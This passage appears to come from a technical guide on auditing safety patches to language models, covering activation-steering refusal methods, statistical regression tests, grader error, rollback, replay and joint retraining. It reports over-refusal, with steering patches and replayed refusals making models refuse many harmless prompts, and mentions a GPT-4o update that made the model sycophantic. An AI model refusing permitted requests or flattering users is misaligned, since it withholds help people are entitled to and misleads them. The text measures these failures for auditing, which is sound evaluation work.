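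Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchBench* how much damage an auditor can find by testing harmless prompts that resemble a harmful request. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave usable help with a harmful request. For each case they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts, five that kept the structure of the original request and five that reused its alarming words. With the original request, this makes 30 prompts per case.

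They then tested four forms of *activation steering*, which leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the model's internal activity towards refusal as it runs. AST does this on every prompt, CAST does it only when the activity resembles that for harmful prompts, and the other two adjust the push to the prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Nearby harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
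|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of nearby harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. A developer who relied on MMLU would have thought the patch harmless. An audit needs harmless prompts that test for refusals triggered by alarming words and others that test for refusals triggered by the structure of the request, because AlphaSteer on this model caused few of the first kind of refusal but many of the second.

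The balance also changes from model to model, so a developer can't rely on another model's results. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, CAST preserved 94.6% of the harmless answers but refused only 44.6% of the harmful prompts.

PatchBench tests one steering patch per model, so it measures collateral damage to ordinary behaviour but not to earlier patches. Canesse and colleagues leave interference between patches to future work. A developer could begin to measure it by rerunning the same 30 prompts after each later patch.

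Test prompts lose their value if they get into the training data. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of known jailbreaks from an attacking model that supplied no training data. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, and this selection effect lowers the earlier models' scores. OpenAI cautions that the scores don't represent ordinary use.

A patch's own tests can make it look better than it is. If a developer collects prompts on which the model happened to fail, the model will answer some of them correctly on a second try even without the patch. To avoid this bias, the developer can measure the score before the patch on fresh prompts of the same kind.

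### Rerunning the tests, and how many prompts they need

After every patch, the developer reruns every test set and adds a row to the patch-by-step table. Similarly, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). With 20 patches and 200 prompts for each, a full rerun takes 4,000 replies, which is usually far cheaper than training a model.

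Suppose an earlier patch scores 90% before the newest patch and 80% after it. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the developer can divide it by the variation expected from sampling. With a separate sample of 200 independent prompts for each test, this gives:

z = (0.90 − 0.80) / √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.8

Here 0.85 is the average of the two scores. If nothing had changed, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so 2.8 is fairly strong evidence of a real drop. With 50 prompts per test, the same drop gives a z of 1.4, and chance alone would produce a z at least that far from zero about 16% of the time.

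Small tests usually miss a drop in the true score from 90% to 80%. A test with 200 prompts in each sample has about an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% level. With 50 prompts in each sample, the chance is under 30%.

If the drop in a patch's score isn't statistically significant, that doesn't prove the patch has survived. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, describes a regression on hateful images as not significant, which means chance could explain it, but a real decline might also fit the data. If a patch scores 90% on two separate samples of 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change still extends about six points in each direction. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check whether the interval rules out anything worse.

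#### Paired tests

A fixed test set allows a more sensitive comparison, because the developer can see what happened to each prompt. Let *b* be the number of prompts that worked before the new patch and fail after it, and *c* the number that failed before and work now. Prompts with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of change, so McNemar's test ignores them:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

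If successes fall from 180 to 160 because 22 prompts stopped working and 2 started, z is 20/√24, or about 4.1, instead of 2.8. If 36 stopped and 16 started, z is again about 2.8, because so many changes in both directions suggest that many of them are random. When the two counts, *b* and *c*, are small, the developer should calculate the exact probability, treating each change as a fair coin toss.

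In the 2023 drift study, GPT-3.5 directly answered 2 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 8 in June. Treated as separate samples, these results give a z of 1.95, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the two versions differed on exactly six questions, so all six changes were in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This still isn't strong evidence, because the study compared two models on eight tasks, and more comparisons make a chance result like this more likely.

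The developer should also rerun the same model, with no patch between runs, to measure how much its answers vary by chance. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey and found that two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. The March and June versions differed on 27%, far more than random variation could explain.

#### Related prompts and grading errors

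These calculations assume independent prompts, but paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a set of 200 prompts contains ten paraphrases of each of 20 requests, and results for paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The set is then only as informative as about 36 independent prompts (200/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Adding new requests therefore helps more than adding paraphrases of existing ones.

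Automatic graders also make errors. Canesse and colleagues used WildGuard to decide whether a reply was a refusal, and checked it against human judgments of 202 replies. It missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly counted 4 of 124 other replies as refusals. With these error rates, true refusal rates of 90% and 80% would appear as about 77.6% and 69.4%, shrinking the gap between them from ten points to about eight.

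A constant bias like this does less harm than a change of grader between runs, which could look like a regression. Developers should save the replies so they can grade old and new ones with the same grader.

### Too many comparisons

Twenty patches make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of an earlier and a later patch. Even if no patch interfered with any other, a developer who tested each pair at the 5% level would find an apparent effect in about 9.5 of them, roughly half losses and half gains. Investigating all of these would waste time, and "repairing" a patch that had lost nothing would add another change to the model.

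The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 190 tests, each needs a probability below 0.026%, or a z above about 3.65. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The fall from 90% to 80% on two separate samples of 200 would no longer be significant, but the paired result with 22 losses and 2 gains would be. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the fall with separate samples, the developer would need about 510 prompts per test instead of 200.

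That may be too strict for an audit, where missing a real loss can do more harm than checking a false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the *share* of alarms that are false. The developer ranks the 190 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a limit of *i* × 10% / 190. The last result below its limit counts as an alarm, as does every result ranked before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms to 10% or less.

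The number of tests to correct for also depends on the decision. At the twentieth release, the developer has to decide whether the new patch damaged any of the 19 before it, so correcting for 19 tests is reasonable. Correcting for all 190 tests across the twenty releases makes sense for a claim about the model's whole history.

Auditors can also use the 5% level as a first screen and retest each flagged pair with fresh prompts. If nothing has changed, a second test at 5% reduces the 9.5 false alarms to about 0.5. Retesting also makes the audit less sensitive, because a real loss has to be detected twice. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time. For the most dangerous behaviours, a single alarm should be enough to delay a release.

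Comparing each row only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If each of ten patches lowers an earlier patch's score by one percentage point, no single drop will stand out, but the total loss is ten points. So the developer should also compare each patch's current score with its score just after it was made.

### Testing for blocking and for the effect of order

If the newest patch scores badly from the start, the developer should retrain it on an unpatched copy of the model, with the same data and settings. Adding the stored weight change to the copy isn't enough, because the developer computed that change for the already patched model. The retrained copy's score goes in the control row of the patch-by-step table. If it is much higher than the deployed model's score, this suggests that earlier patches are blocking the new one.

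Two training runs can differ by chance even with identical data, and more test prompts won't remove that difference. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows how much results vary by chance. If the gap between the two runs persists across seeds, the developer can find the cause by training the new patch on copies of the model that contain only some of the earlier patches. Testing half of the earlier patches at a time is quicker than removing them one by one, but it can mislead if two patches block the new one only in combination.

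The evidence for running this test on language models is weaker than for the other comparisons. In Zhou's controlled experiment, having learned a wrong fact slowed the correction by only about 5%, if at all. Heavy harmful training made a later safety repair much less effective on Llama 3.1 8B, but that experiment lacked the control needed to prove blocking. A developer with little money could reserve the test for patches that perform worse than expected.

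In step 4b, the auditor keeps the copy and applies the later patches to it as well, to see whether the patch fades faster on the heavily patched model. So far only Underwood's data on people suggest that it would, which is enough to justify an experiment but not yet to make the step routine.

Trying other orders takes a lot of compute because each one requires retraining. Three patches have six possible orders, five have 120, and twenty have more than two quintillion. It is usually most useful to swap the newest patch with the one it seems to have damaged, starting from the model version that preceded both.

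If two patches are applied in both orders and whichever comes first loses its effect, later training is simply overriding the earlier patch. If the same patch loses its effect in both orders, it is probably more fragile. Among Arif and colleagues' prefixes, the toxicity patch lost the most effect but had also come first, so either explanation could apply. If one order preserves both patches, the developer can rebuild the model in that order.

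### Finding out what is left, then repairing it

Before repairing a lost patch, the developer should find out whether its effect has been erased or only hidden. The easiest test is to change the prompt. In the 2023 study, removing the formatting marks showed that GPT-4 could still write working code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed sensitivity to the prompt among the hard problems in evaluating language models, so the developer should try several wordings before concluding that an ability is gone.

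If new prompts don't bring the behaviour back, the developer can try held-out recovery on a separate copy and compare the results with those from a control copy that never had the patch.

#### Rollback

Rollback is the best first response when the newest patch causes serious harm and the previous version is still available. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap and began a full rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. Restoring a whole version also removes the update's improvements, so it is mainly a temporary measure.

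Removing an older patch while keeping newer ones is riskier, because later edits may have compensated for its side effects, as the two-edit example showed. Patches kept outside the weights are easier to remove. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) handles unlearning requests by having a language model summarize the unwanted material as readable rules. When a question is close to that material, the system retrieves the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. To reverse a request, the developer deletes its rules.

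After three rounds of requests, covering hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, the system refused 94–96% of the hazardous questions put to Qwen3-14B and only 3% of MMLU questions. The final collection of rules is the same in any order, so Pan and Wang say that the method is free of interference between requests. But the rules could still interfere with one another when the system uses them. It retrieves only the few rules nearest to each question, so newer rules could displace an older one. It also checks how far a question is from the nearest groups of unwanted material. Adding groups can reduce that distance but not increase it, so more harmless questions may reach the stage where the system can refuse them. A developer would therefore still have to rerun the old tests after adding rules. The unwanted knowledge also stays in the weights, available to anyone who can use the model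 without the rules.

#### Replay

Replaying an older patch's training examples works well when the developer still wants that patch alongside the newer one, especially if the recovery test restored it quickly. The replayed examples should include harmless neighbours, as the tests do, because replaying refusals made Mistral-7B refuse most of the harmless requests in one benchmark. The test prompts themselves must stay out of the training data.

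#### Joint retraining

If several patches keep damaging one another, the developer can return to the unpatched model and train it on all the current patches together. For edits, this does better than ordinary sequential updates in both the linear theory and the tests with 10,000 facts. It is less certain that this holds for a dozen safety patches, because they have no single edit key and may share much more of the model.

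Joint training can't reconcile patches that contradict each other, so the log has to record which ones are out of date. Joint training also requires the developer to have kept the training data, which can be impossible for unlearning when the request is to delete the data itself. In that case, the developer may have to choose between removing the material again in a new way and blocking it from outside the model.

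Any repair is another patch, so the developer should give it its own log entry and rerun every earlier test before releasing it.
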